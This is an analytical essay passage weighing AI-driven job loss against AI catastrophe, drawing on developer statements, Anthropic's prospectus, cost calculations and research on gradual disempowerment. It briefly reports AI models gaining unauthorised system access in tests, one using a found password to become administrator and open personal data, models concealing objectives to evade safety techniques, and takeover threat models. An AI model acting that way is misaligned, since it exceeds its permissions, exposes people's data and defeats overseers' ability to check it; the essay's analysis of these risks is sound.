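Elon Musk, who founded xAI, regards the end of necessary work as a good thing. In November 2025 he predicted that work would become optional within ten to twenty years, and that people would do it for enjoyment, like sport. In March 2024 he had put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10% or 20%. If both remarks reflect what he thinks, he must consider catastrophe far worse than job loss, which he doesn't count as a harm at all. But his prediction describes an eventual outcome, and would be little help to people who lose their jobs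 before anyone has arranged for them to live well without work.

| Developer | On jobs | On catastrophe | Ranking stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | New jobs usually replace old ones (June 2025) | Misuse and loss of control are the main worries (June 2025) | Yes, in CNN's account |
| OpenAI | Early losses smaller than expected, but may still come (May 2026) | Extinction risk belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war (May 2023) | No |
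| Microsoft AI | AI able to do most white-collar work within 18 months (reported May 2026) | Superintelligence should stay under human control (November 2025) | No |
| Meta | Opposes automating all valuable work (July 2025) | New safety concerns call for care over open release (July 2025) | No |
| xAI | Work becomes optional (November 2025) | 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity (March 2024) | No |
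| Anthropic | "Decent possibility" of a lot of enduring loss (June 2026) | AI takeover a real risk, but not bound to happen (January 2026) | No |

None of these leaders puts job losses first. They disagree much more about jobs than about catastrophe, with views ranging from Amodei's warning of a lasting underclass to Musk's prediction of a life of leisure.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares to the American public has to be more careful than an executive giving an interview. It must first publish a prospectus that lists "risk factors", meaning anything that might hurt the investment. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI filed its own papers confidentially in June. The regulator can review a confidential draft before the public sees it, so OpenAI's risk factors did not become public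 with the announcement.

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Much of it covers ordinary business problems, such as keeping staff and paying for computing power under contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

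Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company also said its most capable models could already give meaningful help to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Mills writes that Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

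Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, highlights two warnings about Anthropic’s ability to manage such a risk. The first is that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which might make it harder for Anthropic to measure whether they were aligned. The second is that a catastrophe could cause more damage than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover.

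The prospectus also lists job displacement. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic treats it, like every other harm on the list, only as a possible cost to the company. He wants a second document on how these harms would affect everyone else. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and nothing about workers losing their skills as a result. Nolan quotes a related warning that AI could concentrate power and wealth "both within and between countries" and so destabilise the world order.

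Chakravorti's objection describes the prospectus accurately, but a prospectus exists to tell investors about risks to their money, so it is poor evidence of how Anthropic ranks the two dangers. A catastrophe caused by its models could bankrupt the company, whereas job losses caused by them would come with revenue from the employers who had cut the jobs, and would hurt shareholders mainly if they led to new taxes, regulation or a public backlash. A company that cared only about its share price would therefore also give catastrophe more prominence.

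### Does alarm sell the product?

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) says critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they are dangerous. Such marketing could plausibly work, because a model that could help to build a weapon also seems capable of handling a company's accounts, and a supplier that talks openly about its safety concerns seems careful. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, and suggests that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways its main selling point.

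If alarm helped sell shares, one would expect to find it in Anthropic's prospectus. Mills calls the prospectus's risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the company was playing down the danger. He complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

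Both can be right, because the prospectus is extreme compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with Anthropic's own public statements, such as Amodei's 25% estimate. The prospectus includes the sentence "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", which leaves open whether the company agrees.

This is weak evidence against the marketing charge. Investors may want a different pitch from customers. A company is also harder to sue over a danger it has warned investors about, so even a firm that thought extinction was a fantasy might mention it. But candour can also create legal risk. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

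Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November 2026 IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The warnings evidently did not scare investors away, but the company's rapid growth is enough to explain their enthusiasm, so the sale's success doesn't settle the matter.

Warnings from people with something to lose are better evidence of sincerity. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. The researcher left shortly before the company was due to list its shares, so the resignation is unlikely to have been meant to promote them. This shows that some staff mean what they say about catastrophe, though the company may still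 find the subject useful at times.

### Why the talk about jobs softened

The opposite charge is that executives stopped frightening people about jobs once they had shares to sell. Rogelberg's headline links the softer remarks that Altman and Amodei made in May 2026 to the stock market listings they were preparing. In *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario*, published in The Wall Street Journal on 11 June, Bindley (2026) reported that technology executives had sounded more optimistic for about a month. Gizmodo said the message had changed from "meet your replacement" to "meet your new coworker".

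The timing of Altman's remarks fits an effort to calm investors fairly well, since OpenAI announced its filing about two weeks after he said he had been wrong. Amodei's timing fits poorly, because he stopped offering reassurance when it would have helped most. He made reassuring remarks about automation in early May, but published his warning about enduring displacement in June, the month in which Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had filed. He was still warning about entry-level jobs in November, when Anthropic's shares began trading.

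A new listing also can't explain optimism at companies that have been on the stock market for years. Hassabis was relaxed about jobs in June 2025, when Google was already publicly traded. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, believes that AI will not affect the number of jobs, according to Rogelberg. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so he has a commercial interest in saying so, but that interest is unrelated to a new listing.

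Public opinion may explain more. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) cites an August poll in which 61% of American adults thought AI would mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, while 21% expected more. In another poll, 73% of Americans under 30 expected fewer jobs over the next two decades. An executive who predicts mass unemployment to this audience invites regulation and annoys their own employees.

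The executives, including Altman, explain this by saying that the job losses had not arrived. The figures available at the time gave Altman some support. Fortune, citing Peter McCrory's analysis for Anthropic, reports that US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 and that the number of job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people. Yet Axios found that AI was the most commonly cited reason for American job cuts in July. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so this doesn't prove that Altman was wrong to worry less. But if the data was really why he changed his mind in May, worse data should make him more worried again.

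Altman's and Amodei's views may also have changed less than the headlines suggested. Hoover, a correspondent at Business Insider, points out that both had hedged their warnings, and that nobody knows how far AI will affect work. She adds that "uncertainty isn't easy to sell" to regulators, the stock market or anxious workers. Reporters also have trouble conveying it. In 2025 they presented a forecast of what could happen as a coming jobs apocalypse, and in 2026 they described a partial correction as a retreat.

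Hoover thinks AI has a bad reputation and can improve it by proving useful to the average person. Amodei has responded to this kind of advice by saying that public worry about AI is not a marketing problem. If people are worried because their jobs may really be at risk, a more cheerful tone from executives will not help them. His response is consistent with most of what he has said since 2025, but less so with his remarks in May.

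Commercial interest could still distort what these companies say, because it affects the two warnings differently. Warning about catastrophe can help a developer win customers who want a careful supplier, whereas warning about job losses mostly alarms workers and voters, even if employers also learn from it how much they might save. A developer following its interests would therefore keep warning about catastrophe and say less about jobs. Altman's statements in 2026 fit that pattern, since he softened his view on jobs in May and backed pacing in September. Amodei, however, has kept up both warnings. To the extent that the commercial pressure is real, it makes job losses look like a lower priority than the executives privately think they are.

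## The arguments for putting catastrophe first

A company can have a commercial motive for warning about catastrophe and still be right to worry about it most. People who put catastrophe first argue that it could harm far more people than unemployment, that it might be irreversible, that governments are less prepared for it, and that AI developers have more control over its cause. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others, and some apply only to certain kinds of catastrophe.

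### The scale of the harm

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give two reasons why a nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI disaster would be so bad. It could kill billions of people, and it could end humanity, which would prevent an enormous number of future people from living good lives. Longtermists, who care especially about humanity's long-term future, often stress the second reason.

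Shulman and Thornley think governments can't base policy on the value of future generations, because many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed. The argument also "overshoots", because a loss that large would justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. Amodei warned against the same logic in his January 2026 essay, writing that treating no action as too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake "simply leads to backlash".

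Shulman and Thornley therefore count only the deaths. They describe a ten-year package of measures, including vaccine research, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, that would cost the United States less than $400 billion. They expect it to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, and the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would benefit Americans alive today.

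The package passes this test even if foreigners and future generations are given no weight. Its weakest number is the 0.1 points, which rests on the authors' judgement that the measures would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like ours. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest goes on defences against pandemics, so the case is stronger for preventing catastrophes in general than for preventing those caused by AI. It also compares the benefits of prevention with its cost, not with the harm of unemployment.

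### A worked comparison with unemployment

A rough calculation can compare the two harms directly. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so a ten-point rise in unemployment would put 17 million out of work. Losing a job can shorten a person's life. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched Pennsylvania employment records from the 1970s and 1980s to death records, and compared men who left firms during mass layoffs with similar men who did not. Death rates among the men who left were 50–100% higher than expected in the year after the job loss, and still 10–15% higher twenty years later. If the increase lasts for life, a man who loses his job at 40 loses 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

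If 17 million workers each lose 1.25 years of life, the total is about 21 million years. If 8 billion people died with an average of 40 years left, the total would be 320 billion years. The first total is about 0.007% of the second, or one in 15,000. If the chance of extinction is higher than that, the expected loss of life from extinction is greater, even if the job losses are certain.

The Pennsylvania figure is probably too high for an average worker. The men had held their jobs for years and lost them in a severe recession, and Sullivan and von Wachter found little effect on men near retirement. But the figure may be too low if AI leaves displaced workers no other jobs, because the Pennsylvania men were, in the long run, about as likely to have work as anyone else, at 15–20% lower pay. Even tripling the figure would raise the break-even chance of extinction only to about 0.02%.

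A more serious problem is that the sum counts only American deaths. People who lose their jobs also lose income and often a sense of purpose, which Amodei considers more important. The table adds these losses using made-up numbers. It assumes that being out of work makes each of the next twenty years 30% worse, and that the worldwide harm is twenty times the American harm.

| What the sum counts | Loss from unemployment, in years of life | Break-even chance of extinction |
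|---|---|---|
| Earlier deaths among 17 million Americans | 21 million | 0.007% |
| The same, plus twenty years that are each 30% worse | 123 million | 0.04% |
| The same harm at twenty times the scale | 2.5 billion | 0.8% |

The break-even chance rises more than a hundredfold, but it is still lower than many published estimates of the risk. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% (in a post quoted in Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, by contrast has "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human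 extinction*).

None of these estimates is based on a track record. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, researchers' answers changed implausibly when the questions were worded slightly differently. The calculation therefore can't settle the dispute, because people will put extinction first if they take the 5% estimate even somewhat seriously, but not if they agree with LeCun.

Political instability doesn't fit into the table. Mass unemployment might bring down governments or start conflicts, making a catastrophe more likely. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one of the AI experts surveyed said people wrongly trace catastrophic risk to rogue AI rather than to "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

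The totals also don't show where the next dollar should go, which depends on how much it would reduce each risk. Suppose a jobs programme spared a fifth of the 17 million workers. Counting only deaths, it would save about 4 million years of life. The same money spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.0013 percentage points to do as much good. That might be easy or impossible. Nobody could measure the change afterwards, whereas a government can estimate how many people a jobs programme kept in work.

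### Harm that nobody can undo

If people lost control of AI systems more capable than themselves, they might not get a second chance, whereas a government that handles a recession badly can look at the unemployment figures and try something else. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

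Irreversibility is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it applies to only some catastrophes. If a swarm of agents did the damage that Amodei warned about, companies could rebuild. An attack that killed 60 people would meet California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, and society would recover from it. The deaths would be permanent, but so were those of the Pennsylvania workers. Job loss might also become irreversible if workers lost the power to bargain for a share of the wealth.

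Caution can do irreversible harm too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, some patients will die because it was slowed down. Amodei still wants to slow down because he thinks the extra safety work would reduce the risk enough to justify it. His case depends on how much the delay would achieve, and irreversibility alone can't support it.

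### What governments already have

Governments have long dealt with unemployment, and they can respond by paying benefits, cutting taxes, or borrowing to create jobs. They have no comparable tools for dealing with an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

Amodei's June 2026 policy essay fits this argument, although he doesn't make it outright. For job losses, he mostly proposes adding to familiar tools, for example with insurance that makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. For dangerous models, he wants mandatory testing based on aviation safety, which would need new standards and qualified evaluators. Eadicicco and Stewart report that Hassabis told CNN in June 2025 that there should be an international agreement on how AI is used, but that it was "looking difficult" given the state of geopolitics.

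The contrast is clearest for loss of control, because governments already have some defences against biological weapons. They have an international convention, and in its 2023 budget the Biden administration asked for $88.2 billion over five years to guard against biological threats. These defences may be inadequate, as Shulman and Thornley think.

Existing institutions are also less suited to lasting job losses than to a recession. Unemployment insurance supports people between jobs, and most American states pay it for no more than about six months. If demand for workers stayed low, as Amodei fears, governments would have to support a large part of the population indefinitely. He suggests they could pay for this by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. He also complains that Congress can take several years to act, by which time AI may have changed completely.

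### Who controls the cause

Anthropic decides how to train and test Claude, but a bank that uses Claude decides whether to lay off its junior analysts. A developer might therefore reasonably concentrate on the dangers it can prevent itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed cyberattacks that their models had carried out in 2026. According to ABC News, the developers had removed safeguards in every case to test the limits of AI. Presumably they could have left those safeguards in place.

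This may be why Amodei treats the two dangers so differently in his September essay. He lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, but both of his reasons for slowing down concern loss of control. One is that AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand it. The other is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Anthropic has also committed, without waiting for its rivals, to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

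Developers also have some control over job losses, since they can encourage customers to do more with their existing staff, as Amodei says Anthropic does. But Fortune reports that he wrote in January that the market would "inevitably produce both" this outcome and staff cuts, so he doesn't expect encouragement to prevent job losses for good. Developers' control over catastrophe is limited too. Most of Amodei's plan for pacing depends on other companies and governments, because a rival could build the model that Anthropic held back.

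Slowing AI development would also help with both problems. If models improve more slowly, workers have longer to retrain and governments longer to prepare. Amodei says pacing would give society more time to decide how to use AI. A developer that slows down only because it fears losing control would still delay some job losses, so which risk it ranks first matters less for this decision than it seems.

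### The claim of people harmed now

Many people would object to the worked comparison even if its numbers were carefully chosen, because it allows a one-in-15,000 chance of extinction to outweigh certain hardship for 17 million people. In their view, a likely harm to people we can identify should take priority over a speculative harm to everyone. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy parties in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

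The objection to weighing disasters by their probability and size is strongest when the probability is tiny, because a large enough disaster would still outweigh almost any present need. It is weaker if the chance of catastrophe is a few per cent. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that the hype about existential risk is "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening".

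Shulman and Thornley reply with an argument that doesn't depend on future generations, since most of the people a catastrophe would kill in the next decade are alive today. They estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in that time, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Road safety protects present people even though we can't yet name those who will crash, and the same is true of preventing catastrophe. The 1% estimate is uncertain, though, and AI is the most speculative part of it.

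The objection also applies less well to mass unemployment than its supporters may assume. A graduate who can't find a first job because of AI has the full claim of a person suffering now. But most of the 17 million workers in the example are hypothetical, and Anthropic's head of economics found no material rise in US unemployment as of July 2026. Someone who might lose a job in 2030 is no more identifiable than someone who might die in a pandemic that year. The case for putting future job losses first therefore has to be that they are more likely, which they probably are according to Amodei's forecasts.

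AI experts don't agree on an order either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts could each choose three of 24 risks as their greatest concerns for 2025–2030. Only 26.8% chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation and disinformation followed, and job losses were not in the top five.

### Does talk of extinction draw attention away?

Someone could accept that extinction would be worse than unemployment and still want companies to talk about extinction less. On this view, people have limited attention, and warnings about extinction divert it from harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that called such warnings "fearmongering". Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, adds that a decade of these warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because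 investors respond by putting in billions more.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT attracted it and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. It accepts that talk of extinction could distract people if that talk dealt only with imaginary future systems and explicitly played down current harms.

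Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 participants in February, 3,000 in May and 4,800 in June. All were American except 1,500 Britons in May. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

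Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how the existential-threat items changed the ratings. The adjusted P-value indicates how easily chance could produce such a change, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

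| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
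| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If existential warnings distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. The only drop came in the May experiment, where participants who had read the warnings thought immediate harms would have less impact. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent sign of distraction, though reading five short news items is very different from seeing years of coverage.

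A later study suggests that warnings about extinction may be too ineffective to displace many other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms such as job losses. However, they were looking for messages that mobilise people and did not test whether one worry displaces another.

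Neither study shows what happens inside a legislature or a company. A survey participant can worry more about extinction without worrying less about jobs, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hours, and a company can't spend the same salary on both a safety researcher and a labour economist. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

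A House of Lords committee in Britain warned that exaggerated fears about threats to human existence must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks it named were cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. Unemployment was not among them, so even if legislators stopped discussing extinction, they might not spend the time on jobs. To find out, researchers would have to compare hearings, budgets and staffing before and after warnings about extinction became prominent.

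## Whether mass job loss could itself become a catastrophe

Several researchers object to treating unemployment and extinction as separate outcomes when comparing their harms, since they think lasting unemployment could itself lead to a catastrophe. They argue that people whose work nobody needs would lose their influence over governments and companies, perhaps for good, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

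### From lost work to lost influence

Governments and firms depend on people, so they have selfish reasons to treat them reasonably well. A government taxes what people earn and spend, and it needs people to staff its offices, police and army. Firms need workers and customers. Drago and Laine (2025) point out in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that schools, roads and fair courts help citizens but also raise the income a state can tax.

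This dependence gives people bargaining power. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes how workers in North America and Europe won the right to unionise and strike, and calls collective bargaining the foundation of an implicit social contract for labour. But a strike works only if the employer loses something when staff stop working.

AI could end employers' and governments' dependence on people. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in a January 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." If AI does the work, a walkout would cost the employer little. The state could tax AI companies instead of wages, and a government with automated weapons would no longer need soldiers who might disobey. Schools and hospitals would bring little return to whoever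 pays for them, because people's work would no longer be needed.

AI might not remove the dependence completely, because wages could survive even very extensive automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy close to full automation, where total labour income depends on two things multiplied together: how much work still needs a person, and how productive the rest of the economy makes that work. If the first shrinks to a twentieth of its size while the second grows tenfold, labour income halves. If the second grows fortyfold instead, labour income doubles. Wages collapse only if human tasks disappear faster than growth raises their value. The model doesn't try to predict what governments would do once people had lost their labour income.

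In the last step, the loss of influence becomes permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must lose every realistic means of regaining it. Both could happen while people remained numerous and well off. A dictatorship that a general strike could still bring down would meet only the first condition.

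### Three versions of the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, makes the broadest version of the argument. It argues that AI could replace people in culture and government as well as in the economy, and that each loss of influence would make the others worse. It also argues that competition is enough to cause this, even if no person or AI system seeks power. In Duvenaud's example, once machines perform surgery more safely than people, a hospital that lets a human surgeon operate will look irresponsible, however much everyone likes human surgeons. If the same happened in every important job, even ministers and chief executives might end up with no real control.

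Drago and Laine's argument is mostly about financial incentives. Their "intelligence curse" is the incentive for states and companies to stop investing in people once AI brings in the revenue. In an earlier essay, also titled *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago quotes Laine's view that AI which replaces labour "reduces the incentives for society to care about humans". Laine added that such AI also makes those who already hold power more effective and harder to dislodge.

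Amodei made a similar argument in his January 2026 essay, where he treated concentrated wealth as a separate problem from job loss. He wrote that democracy rests on the idea that the economy needs the whole population, and that its "implicit social contract" may stop working if people lose that leverage. A few very rich people could then control government policy without using force. He noted that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP in the Gilded Age, which would be $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei thought AI could create personal fortunes well into the trillions.

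The Rockefeller comparison shows how large today's fortunes are, but it is poor evidence that they will end democracy. The US government broke up Rockefeller's oil company in 1911, and American democracy survived. By Amodei's reasoning, it may have survived because the country still needed its workers. A huge fortune would be more dangerous in a country where everyone else had lost their economic leverage.

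| Version | What causes the loss | Who keeps power | How fast | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Competition to replace people in the economy, culture and government | Possibly nobody | Gradually, with no moment of takeover | Measure human influence, limit AI's role and strengthen democratic control |
| Drago and Laine | States and companies no longer gain from investing in people | States, AI companies and owners of scarce resources | As AI replaces workers and taxes on their work dry up | Strong institutions and an economy that still relies on people |
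| Amodei | Extreme wealth, and a population without economic leverage | A small, very rich group | Perhaps already starting | Progressive taxes, philanthropy and companies that stay out of political alliances |

The authors disagree most about remedies. Amodei's taxes could give everyone an income but would not make anyone needed, so the incentive that worries Drago and Laine would remain. Kulveit and colleagues make the related point that redistribution would leave people dependent on the state for their living at a time when the state relied on them least.

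The versions differ less about speed than the table suggests. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the most likely course is a slow loss followed by a fast one. People's ties to the state would weaken as the military automated, and then a coup or something similar would complete the loss. If he is right, job loss would remove one of the main protections against the catastrophe but might never appear as its direct cause.

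### What oil states suggest

Some governments already need little from their people's work because most of their country's income comes from a resource such as oil. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Many suffer from the "resource curse", with slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect states that get most of their income from AI to face the same incentives.

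One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but where about 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence about incentives, because unmined minerals bring in no income and the country has suffered long wars.

Drago and Laine also quote a better comparison, by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

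Eibl and Hertog explain that rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan didn't need his subjects' taxes or votes, but he had reason to fear an uprising. This is a problem for the simplest version of the argument about job loss, because people can have leverage even when the state doesn't need their work. Drago and Laine reply that AI would take away this leverage too, since a government could use it to detect nearly every threat and use cheap autonomous drones to defeat a revolt. They may be right, but that would require automated policing and weapons as well as mass unemployment.

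Oman also shows that the resource curse is easy to overstate. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. Oman's record on child deaths makes that hard to believe. The paper is more persuasive when it recommends that governments pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

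In Norway, oil made ordinary people richer. The state put its oil money into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine credit good government for this, and quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had little corruption, working courts and a stable democracy dating from 1905, long before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

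Other research supports this explanation. *Margin Play* (2026), which simulates the effects of oil exploration in northern Brazil, attributes the different outcomes in Norway and Nigeria to institutions built before or during oil production. It cites a study of 3,800 African districts, which found that resource income did more good where institutions were stronger. The two-country comparisons are much weaker evidence. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that institutions were the cause.

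Even if institutions explain Norway's success, they might not be enough to protect people from AI. Oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the government still needs its people to work and pay taxes. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a windfall, but not that it would survive if its people became economically unnecessary, which has not yet happened in any country.

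The comparison could also overstate the danger, because AI may never produce anything like oil income. An oil state earns far more from each barrel than it costs to pump, a kind of surplus economists call a rent. Competition between AI companies could drive prices down until little surplus remained. In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), computing power earns a lasting rent only while it is scarce. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes a large, durable rent, equal to about an eighth of the country's output in its main case, and says its whole analysis depends on this assumption.

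That simulation also assumes that foreigners own the rent, which would be realistic for most countries, since only a few have leading AI companies. Governments in the other countries would lose taxes on wages without gaining an equivalent of oil revenue. They might still want to look after their people, as Norway's government did, but they would have much less money to do it.

### Whether votes and shares could replace wages

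*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, answers the disempowerment argument by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are an encouraging example of voters without jobs. They can't strike, but democracies pay them pensions, partly because they vote in large numbers. However, they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and the state needs those workers. It is less clear how a government would treat a population in which almost nobody worked.

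Votes also protect people less if those in power can shape what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority support and can pay to change public opinion. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, a single elite divides the public faster, but two competing elites may instead try to unite the public to shut each other out. The model gives a reason to worry that votes will protect people less, but the outcome depends on whether anyone can still challenge the people in charge.

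Voters may not choose redistribution either. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research linking exposure to automation with support for right-wing populist parties, which often oppose wider welfare payments. Even if voters did secure a basic income, Duvenaud thinks politics could become unstable, because many people could get ahead only by campaigning for a larger payment. Governments would then have a reason to limit their citizens' influence. He also doubts that governments would let people use AI that could organise an effective protest against them.

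A more serious objection is that people would still own the capital. Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI-enabled coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the money. So Davidson doesn't see why everyone would lose power. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing it. He guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

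This is a strong objection to the claim that nobody would keep power, but Davidson accepts much of the rest of the argument. He writes that only a small fraction of people would own significant capital, and agrees that states could lose their incentive to serve citizens whose labour has no value. A worker who owns almost nothing would see little difference between a few billionaires holding power and nobody holding it.

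Governments could spread ownership more widely, as Norway has done with its oil fund. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys proposed policies for an economy in which AI can do every job. But shares and benefits are worth something only as long as the state enforces property rights and keeps paying. If it stopped, people who lived entirely on dividends could not fall back on wages, as someone who loses their savings today can, and they could not strike in protest.

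### Whether slow harm leaves time to correct it

Davidson also thinks most of the work on this problem can wait. People may recognise an AI takeover only when it is too late, but a gradual loss of influence would give them years to study what was happening, with help from increasingly capable AI.

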